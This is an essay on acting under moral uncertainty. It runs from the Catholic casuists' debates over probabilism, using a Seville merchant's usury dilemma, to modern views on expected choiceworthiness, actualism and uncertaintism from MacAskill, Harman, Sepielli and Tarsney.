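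The argument now depends on its first premise. Probabilists cited Aquinas's remark in *Question Seventeen* that a precept binds a person only through his knowledge of it, and added that knowledge implies certainty. They also argued that a law does not bind until the lawgiver has promulgated it (made it known), and that he has not done so while serious opinion is divided about what he commands. They thought God is no stricter than the Church, whose rules of interpretation required judges to read an unclear law against a legislator who could have put it more plainly.

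Equiprobabilists made two replies. First, the division of opinion shows only that the law has *probably* not been promulgated, and whether such a law binds is the question in dispute. Second, if the contract is in fact usury, a merchant who signs it in good faith commits a material sin (a wrong without guilt), which he could not do if the law had never been promulgated. Anyone who grants, as the casuists did, that the merchant risks a material sin will find the second reply hard to answer.

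The principle also seems better suited to enacted laws than to morality. *Christian Moral Principles*, by the Catholic moralist Germain Grisez, recommends something like equiprobabilism for enacted rules, but for moral norms it tells people to follow whichever opinion they judge more likely to be true. This distinction makes sense because a legislator who writes an obscure tax law is at fault if people do not pay. But if usury is wrong because it exploits the borrower, the merchant exploits him whether or not theologians have settled the question.

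A reflex principle must itself be certain, or it cannot remove the merchant's doubt, and theologians disagreed about these principles too. Probabilists answered that someone who finds the arguments for a principle conclusive can be certain of it even if others disagree. This may satisfy a theologian, but the merchant has no arguments of his own and finds the experts divided on the principles as well. Some probabilists argued that because most theologians were probabilists, equiprobabilists, who accepted the weight of authority, should have regarded probabilism as the more probable view and adopted it. Equiprobabilists replied that a more probable view is still not certain.

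### From Medina to Liguori

Before the late 16th century, leading theologians such as Cajetan were probabiliorists. Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at Salamanca, broke with them in 1577 in a commentary on the *Prima Secundae*, the part of Aquinas's *Summa* that contains q. 19. In his remarks on article 6, where Aquinas asks whether a mistaken conscience excuses, Medina taught that a person may follow a probable opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. Most theologians soon agreed with him. The Jesuit Anthony Terill later wrote that Catholic theologians of every school had been probabilists until 1638, with a few exceptions.

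The reaction against probabilism came in the 1650s, after some writers had counted very weak opinions as probable. The Louvain theologians condemned it in 1655, and in 1656 the Dominicans urged their members to adopt probabiliorism, against the teaching of Medina, himself a Dominican. Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuit casuists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), which Pope Alexander VII condemned in 1657.

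Rome then ruled out the two extremes. Innocent XI condemned laxism in 1679. In 1680 he ordered the Jesuits to let their members write against probabilism, which he disliked but did not forbid. In 1690 the Holy Office condemned the tutiorist thesis of John Sinnich, an Irish theologian at Louvain, that one may not follow even the most probable of probable opinions. The same list of condemned propositions included the one about invincible ignorance of natural law. According to *Christian Moral Principles*, Rome allowed both probabilism and probabiliorism but endorsed neither.

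Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), who became the Church's leading authority on such questions, held the three middle positions in turn. He began as a probabiliorist, defended probabilism in treatises of 1749 and 1755, and adopted equiprobabilism around 1762. On his final view, the merchant may sign if the arguments are evenly balanced, but not if they are 60 to 40 against signing and the difference is clear. After him, most theologians were either probabilists or equiprobabilists, and moderates in the two camps differed little in practice.

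### Pascal and Kant

In Pascal's letters, a good-natured Jesuit explains the system to a visitor. In the fifth letter he says that a single eminent theologian can make an opinion probable, and the visitor replies that he wants what is sure, not what is probable. The eighth letter discusses usury and the "Mohatra" contract, in which a man who needs money buys goods from a merchant on credit at a high price and immediately sells them back to him for less, in cash. This is in effect a loan at interest, yet the Jesuit can cite a casuist who allows it under certain conditions. Pascal complains that people can use the system to find an authority for whatever they already want to do.

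Probabilists answered that the fault lay in lax use of the system. Flimsy arguments do not make an opinion probable, and five or six authors count only if they are prudent, learned and independent. This answers many of Pascal's examples, but it does less to restrain the merchant, who gains 50 ducats if he decides that his authors meet the standard.

Immanuel Kant attacked probabilism in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), defining it as the principle that the mere opinion that an act may well be right is enough to justify doing it. He held, as a "postulate of conscience", that a person must be certain that what he is about to do is not wrong. His example is an inquisitor who condemns a man to death for heresy. Kant asks whether the inquisitor was really as convinced of the revealed doctrine and its meaning as anyone who dares to kill for it must be.

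Kant's definition is unfair to the probabilists, who also required certainty and thought a reflex principle supplied it. Kant could reply that the merchant is certain only that he will not be guilty, and may still be wronging the borrower. But Kant's postulate gives no guidance when both options are risky. If the merchant has already promised his partner the money, refusing to sign may also be wrong, and he cannot be certain that either choice is right.

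His other objection concerns honesty. Di Giulio shows that as early as his lectures of the 1770s, Kant described probabilism as a way for people to persuade themselves that they have acted on principle when they have acted from self-interest. For Kant, the understanding judges the deed, and conscience judges whether the person has examined it carefully and honestly. The merchant would therefore have to ask himself whether he would have found the same theologians convincing if he had stood to lose by their opinion. A probabiliorist needs to ask this too, because if he wants the money he can convince himself that the arguments favour the contract. But probabilism makes self-deception easier, because the merchant only has to convince himself that the favourable opinion is probable, not that it is more probable than the opposing one.

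### Law, conscience and prudence

Probabilists told the merchant to choose his authorities prudently, but some recent theologians think prudence should have had a much larger role. Cloutier and Koerpel (2021), in *Beyond the Law-Conscience Binary in Catholic Moral Thought*, argue that probabilism turned conscience into a conflict between law and freedom. The merchant asks whether the law still binds him or whether he has enough support to escape it, and both sides assume that law and freedom are opposed.

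Ogle (2025), in *Veritatis Splendor and the Persistence of the Law-Conscience Binary*, explains why Catholic theologians still think in these terms, three decades after Pope John Paul II tried to overcome the opposition between law and conscience in an encyclical. Ogle mentions the casuists only in passing, but his diagnosis fits the merchant well. He thinks theologians lack a theory of prudential judgement, the skill of seeing which moral description fits a particular act. Everyone may agree that murder is always wrong and still disagree about whether a given killing was murder or self-defence. A man who sells a car he knows is defective may seem to have made a poor practical judgement, but he has also committed fraud. Ogle concludes that people in doubt need a richer vocabulary of prohibited acts, and so more prohibitions.

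The two camps of theologians in Seville disagree about whether this contract is usury, not about whether usury is wrong. The merchant would do better to ask what he is being paid for than to count theologians. If he shares the risks of the business, he is a partner. If he takes 50 ducats because the other man needs the money, however the business does, he looks like a usurer. Asking this may not settle the matter. Ogle himself accepts that virtuous people can disagree about how a prohibition applies. He cites a dispute between Aquinas and Bonaventure over whether a judge commits murder if he orders the execution of a man he privately knows to be innocent, after a court has found the man guilty. If prudent people still disagree about the contract after looking closely at it, the merchant needs some rule for acting in doubt.

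### The link with the modern debate

Medina set out probabilism in a commentary on Aquinas, which links the casuists directly to him. Their link to present-day philosophers is looser. In a footnote to *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord name Medina, Pascal and Liguori as theologians who discussed similar issues at length, but do not claim that the modern theory descends from their work. They set the Catholic debate aside to keep their book focused, describing it as a debate about what to do when Church Fathers disagreed. That description is too narrow, because the casuists also counted recent theologians as authorities, and the merchant in Seville would mostly have consulted those.

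They refer readers to pages 46–51 of Andrew Sepielli's doctoral thesis, *Along an Imperfectly Lighted Path* (2010), for the relevance of the older debate. Sepielli's main argument counts against probabiliorism. He rejects the advice to do whatever is most probably right, because that act may be terrible if it turns out to be wrong. Compensationists had also considered how grave the possible wrong was, but only to decide whether a person may take the risk. Sepielli compares all the options by their expected value, which depends on how likely each moral view is and how good or bad each option would be if that view were true. He also asks what a person should do if they are unsure about this rule as well, which is the merchant's position when the experts disagree about reflex principles.

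## The doctor, the chimpanzee and the slaveholder, and how to act under moral uncertainty

The merchant in Seville could be sure of avoiding sin by refusing the contract, but Susan, a doctor in an example from MacAskill and colleagues, has no safe option. She has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, at half the welfare of full health. If Charlotte gets it all, she recovers completely. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. Susan is certain that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, but she is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts. Her *credence* (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.5 that it counts as much as a human's and 0.5 that it counts for nothing. She has to act before she can learn more.

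### Expected choiceworthiness

The *choiceworthiness* of an option is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. In Susan's case, it is the total welfare that the theory counts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that, where such figures exist, a person should multiply each figure by her credence in the theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest sum. They call this sum the option's *expected choiceworthiness*.

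| Option | If Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing | If it counts equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting scores much higher than the other two options, and it would still score highest at most other odds. If *p* is Susan's credence that Charlotte's welfare counts equally, the three options score 50, 49 + 49*p* and 100*p*, so splitting is best for any *p* between about 2% and 96%.

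The argument for the rule rests largely on an analogy with ignorance of fact, which the philosopher Frank Jackson illustrated with a similar case. Suppose Susan's patient has one of two conditions and she cannot tell which. One drug would cure him completely if he has the first condition and kill him if he has the second. Another would do the reverse, and a third would almost cure him either way. Susan would be reckless not to give him the third, even though she knows one of the others would be better. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be just as reckless to gamble with Anne's or Charlotte's life on a moral question.

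They compare their rule with two simpler ones. Under My Favorite Theory, a person acts on the moral theory she thinks most likely to be true. Under My Favorite Option, she chooses the act that is most likely to be right. Neither rule leads Susan to split the drug. Splitting falls one unit short of the best option on one view and two units short on the other, so it has no chance of being the right act, while each drastic option has an even chance. If Susan leaned slightly towards one view, both rules would require her to give one patient everything and let the other die.

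My Favorite Theory also depends on how a person counts theories. In another example from the book, Tracy has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. All 98 versions favour the same option, and utilitarianism favours another. Under this rule, Tracy must follow utilitarianism because it is her single most likely theory. My Favorite Option avoids this result but still ignores how much is at stake.

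Among the casuists' systems, probabiliorism comes closest to My Favorite Option, although a probabiliorist could always choose the safe side instead. Compensationism comes closest to expected choiceworthiness because it takes account of the stakes, but it does not rank all the options on one scale. A tutiorist would have no advice for Susan, since none of her options is safe. Probabilism would serve her worst, because respectable authors might defend giving everything to Anne or everything to Charlotte, but nobody who held either view would defend splitting.

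Susan's case is unusually easy to calculate because both of her views give Anne's welfare the same value, which provides a common unit. Harman describes a harder case, in which someone torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism could push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. The utilitarian thinks it wrong to let the five die and the Kantian thinks it wrong to kill the one, but it is hard to compare how serious a wrong is on one theory with how serious the other is on the rival theory. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons often make sense, and they offer a method for putting theories on a common scale when the comparisons do not. Harman thinks nobody needs to solve this puzzle, because she rejects the idea that people should weigh moral theories by their credence in each.

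### Knowingly doing a slight wrong

Susan's choice seems to conflict with Aquinas's view that a person who wills what she judges to be bad has a bad will. She splits the drug knowing that this is slightly wrong on every view she takes seriously.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss nearly the same objection. They define a conscientious person as someone who tries her best to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and cares more about serious wrongs than minor ones. Michael Zimmerman defends the constraint that such a person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, which Susan violates. MacAskill and colleagues replace it with a weaker one: a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong *rather than something she believes to be right*. Susan satisfies this constraint because she doesn't believe that any option is right, only that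 two of them might be.

Aquinas's examples do not help us choose between the two constraints. The man who thinks he must fornicate believes that he has a right option and does not take it when he abstains. Huck does the same when he protects Jim, so both constraints rule out what they do. But the argument of article 5 supports the stronger constraint, because the argument applies whether or not reason presents something else as good. Aquinas also thinks nobody can conclude in conscience that some evil should be done, which is apparently what Susan concludes.

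Aquinas could still accept Susan's choice by questioning whether it is wrong in his sense. MacAskill and colleagues count an act as wrong whenever another option is more choiceworthy, so for them splitting is wrong because it gives up a unit or two of welfare. Aquinas does not think that people sin whenever they fall short of the best, as his remarks about the counsels show. Susan could then judge that splitting is prudent and not bad. She would be unsure about chimpanzees but certain about what to do, like a merchant who had found a reflex principle. MacAskill and colleagues themselves distinguish what morality requires from what a person ought to do while unsure what it requires.

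This solution fails if the cautious option involves something Aquinas does consider a sin. Suppose Susan can split the drug only by lying to a nurse, and both of her moral views count lying as a minor wrong. Splitting still has by far the highest expected choiceworthiness. But Aquinas holds that every lie is a sin and that nobody may lie, even to save a life. He would therefore have to reject the weaker constraint and forbid her to split the drug. That would leave her with two options, either of which might be a grave wrong, and his account of conscience gives her no way to choose between them.

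### Bernard and Bob

Harman uses *uncertaintism* for the view that what a person should do depends on her credences in moral claims. In Harman's basic case, someone is 90% sure that an act is a minor duty and 10% sure that it is gravely wrong. Let the badness of neglecting the duty be 1 and the badness of the grave wrong be *k*. The expected badness is 0.1*k* for acting and 0.9 for refraining, so on this view the person should refrain if *k* is greater than 9. Harman compares refraining to buying fire insurance for a house that will probably never burn.

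Bernard, the slaveholder in her example, lives in the early 19th-century United States and beats his slaves every week if he thinks they have not worked hard enough. He believes this is his duty because it helps to sustain his community's way of life. After hearing some abolitionist speeches, he is only 90% sure of this. He has a 10% credence that the beatings are deeply wrong, and he thinks stopping them would be at most a minor wrong.

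Uncertaintists and Harman agree that Bernard should stop, but for different reasons. Uncertaintists think he is running too great a moral risk, while Harman thinks he should stop because he knows he is beating captives who work for him without pay, and beating them is in fact wrong. The uncertaintist's verdict therefore depends on how far the abolitionists raised Bernard's credence that beating slaves is wrong. If they had raised it only to 1%, uncertaintism would imply that he should stop only if beating slaves would be more than 99 times as bad as failing in his supposed duty. If he had never heard them and had no doubts, it would imply that he should go on. Harman would say he should stop in either case.

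Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he did her twin brother. He has been listening to a speaker who holds that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. Bob is 90% sure that the speaker is mistaken and that refusing to teach Sue would be wrong, but not very seriously wrong. His credences have the same structure as Bernard's, so if teaching her would be wrong enough on the speaker's view, uncertaintism implies that he should refuse.

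Harman thinks he should teach Sue. He knows that refusing would break his promise and treat her worse than her brother because she is female, and he does not believe that women are worse drivers. Sue could reasonably resent a refusal, even if she knew that he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

Harman's alternative is *actualism*, the view that what a person should do usually depends on the true morality and her non-moral beliefs, not on her moral beliefs. An actualist can still be cautious about facts. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise at a shooting range and thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is working behind the targets. She should not shoot, because she might kill someone. Moral beliefs matter only when they are evidence about such facts. If an adviser with sound moral views warns that pressing a button may be gravely wrong, without saying why, the warning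 is a reason to suspect that pressing it may hurt someone.

Harman does not discuss Susan, whose case is harder for actualism. If a chimpanzee's welfare counts equally, actualism implies that Susan should give Charlotte the whole vial and let Anne die, although Susan thinks there is an even chance that this is terribly wrong. If it counts for nothing, she should let Charlotte die. Either way, she should not split the drug. These implications seem less plausible than what Harman says about Bob, probably because readers have already made up their minds about women drivers but not about chimpanzees. Tarsney (2017) warns in *Rationality and Moral Risk* against testing theories of moral uncertainty on moral views that arouse strong reactions. By that standard, Susan's case is a fairer test than Bob's or Bernard's.

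### Harman's main argument

Harman's main argument against uncertaintism has two premises:

1. If uncertaintism is true, people who are certain of a false moral view are blameless when they act on it.
2. They are not always blameless.
3. So uncertaintism is false.

The first premise treats certainty as the highest degree of credence. If credences determine what a person should do, someone who is certain of a false view should act on it. Harman adds that a person is blameworthy only if she did what she should not have done, given her state of mind. So someone who is certain of a false view and does what it requires is not to blame. The second premise rests on cases such as that of Max, the Mafia killer who thinks he is doing his duty.

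An uncertaintist might reply that only justified credences count. Harman answers that if people can ever be justified in holding false moral views, it must be through trusting what others tell them. Max could have acquired his views that way, and she would still blame him. She also denies that justified beliefs are always blameless. For example, a sister may have just enough evidence to justify believing that her brother committed a serious crime, but still owe him the benefit of the doubt.

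In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, Geyer (2018) says the main argument works only against a kind of uncertaintism that nobody defends. He thinks uncertaintists should make claims about what is rational, not about what is morally right. The first premise then fails, since a rational act can still be morally blameworthy. Geyer also becomes less inclined to blame Max as he imagines a fuller background for him, in which everyone Max had reason to trust approved of such killings.

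Harman denied that uncertaintists are talking about how people can best pursue their goals. She imagines Bill, who does not care about morality at all. Uncertaintists still want to say that he should be morally cautious, but it is not obvious why it would be irrational for him to ignore this. MacAskill and colleagues, who also allow the rational reading, reply that a conscientious and rational person with Bill's credences would not take a great moral risk, so Bill acts without a certain virtue if he takes one. This makes the claim a moral one again, but a limited one, because a person can have that virtue and still be to blame for what she does.

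### Sepielli's reply

In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) now makes what a person should do depend on *epistemic probabilities*, the probabilities that people state when they express their credences, instead of on the credences themselves. The two differ in the same way as "it will rain" and "I believe that it will rain", which can be true in different circumstances. Bob's credence in the speaker's view of women is 10%, but Sepielli puts the probability of that view at about zero, because he thinks morality concerns things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role". His uncertaintism therefore does not imply that Bob should refuse.

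This reply does not help Bob, who would put the probability at one in ten. If he tries to follow the rule, he will still refuse to teach Sue. The reply lets other people say he has gone wrong, but only by relying on their own moral views, as Harman does.

Sepielli has a better argument, about guidance. Harman accepts that, given only his moral beliefs, Bob should in a sense refuse to teach Sue, but she finds that sense uninteresting. She compares Bob to Nora, who knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old but has heard Tom deny it. Considering only what Tom says, Nora should agree with him, but there is no point in considering only that. Sepielli replies that a person's moral credences are not an arbitrary selection of her beliefs. Someone who wants to do what is right but does not know what that is can only make her best attempt, which requires considering how likely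 the various moral views are. He suspects that Harman does this too when she is unsure about something important.

Tarsney likewise asks how an actualist can decide what to do. She knows that she should do what the true morality requires, but not what that is. He thinks she must either act on the theory she finds most likely, which makes her moral beliefs relevant after all, or choose without any reason. This overlooks another option for Bob, who can think about Sue and his promise without consulting a theory. But Susan already knows everything relevant about her patients except how much Charlotte matters, and actualism gives her no way to take that doubt into account.

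Uncertaintists face a similar problem one level up, because Susan may also be unsure whether to weigh the stakes or follow the more likely view. Sepielli thinks that different ways of resolving this doubt often lead to the same act. Suppose Susan is far more confident that she should weigh the stakes. She will then weigh them if she follows the more likely of the two rules, and also if she weighs the rules against each other and about as much is at stake on each. She can then be certain what to do without being certain of any rule. Sepielli therefore requires less than the casuists, who needed a reflex principle that was itself certain. He admits that the rules are less likely to agree when a person distinguishes many options and many rules.

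Sepielli also tries to preserve what is right in actualism. He distinguishes what a person should do given the true morality and her beliefs about the facts from what she should do given the probabilities of moral theories. He thinks no overall "should" combines the two, but that this never leaves her torn, because if she is certain of a moral theory she follows it, and if she is not, she can be guided only by the probabilities.

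### Whether the argument needs blame

Tarsney rejects both of Harman's premises. He argues against the second that our wanting to blame one killer does not show that false moral views never excuse wrongdoing. But Harman's argument does not depend on that claim, because if uncertaintism implies that certainty always excuses, a single counterexample would refute uncertaintism.

His objection to the first premise is more successful. He sees nothing paradoxical in blaming someone who acted as she rationally should have, given her good evidence for a false moral view. She would be a victim of bad moral luck. Harman accepts part of this, since she would blame Max even if he were justified in his moral beliefs.

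Aquinas had already separated the two questions centuries earlier. He held that a mistaken conscience always binds but does not always excuse, so he could accept that acting against a false moral view is wrong without accepting that acting on it is blameless. An uncertaintist who takes the same position can blame Bernard for beating his slaves even if Bernard has no doubt that he should. But the uncertaintist must also say that Bernard acts wrongly, or at least irrationally, if he takes pity on them and puts down the whip while still certain that he ought to use it.
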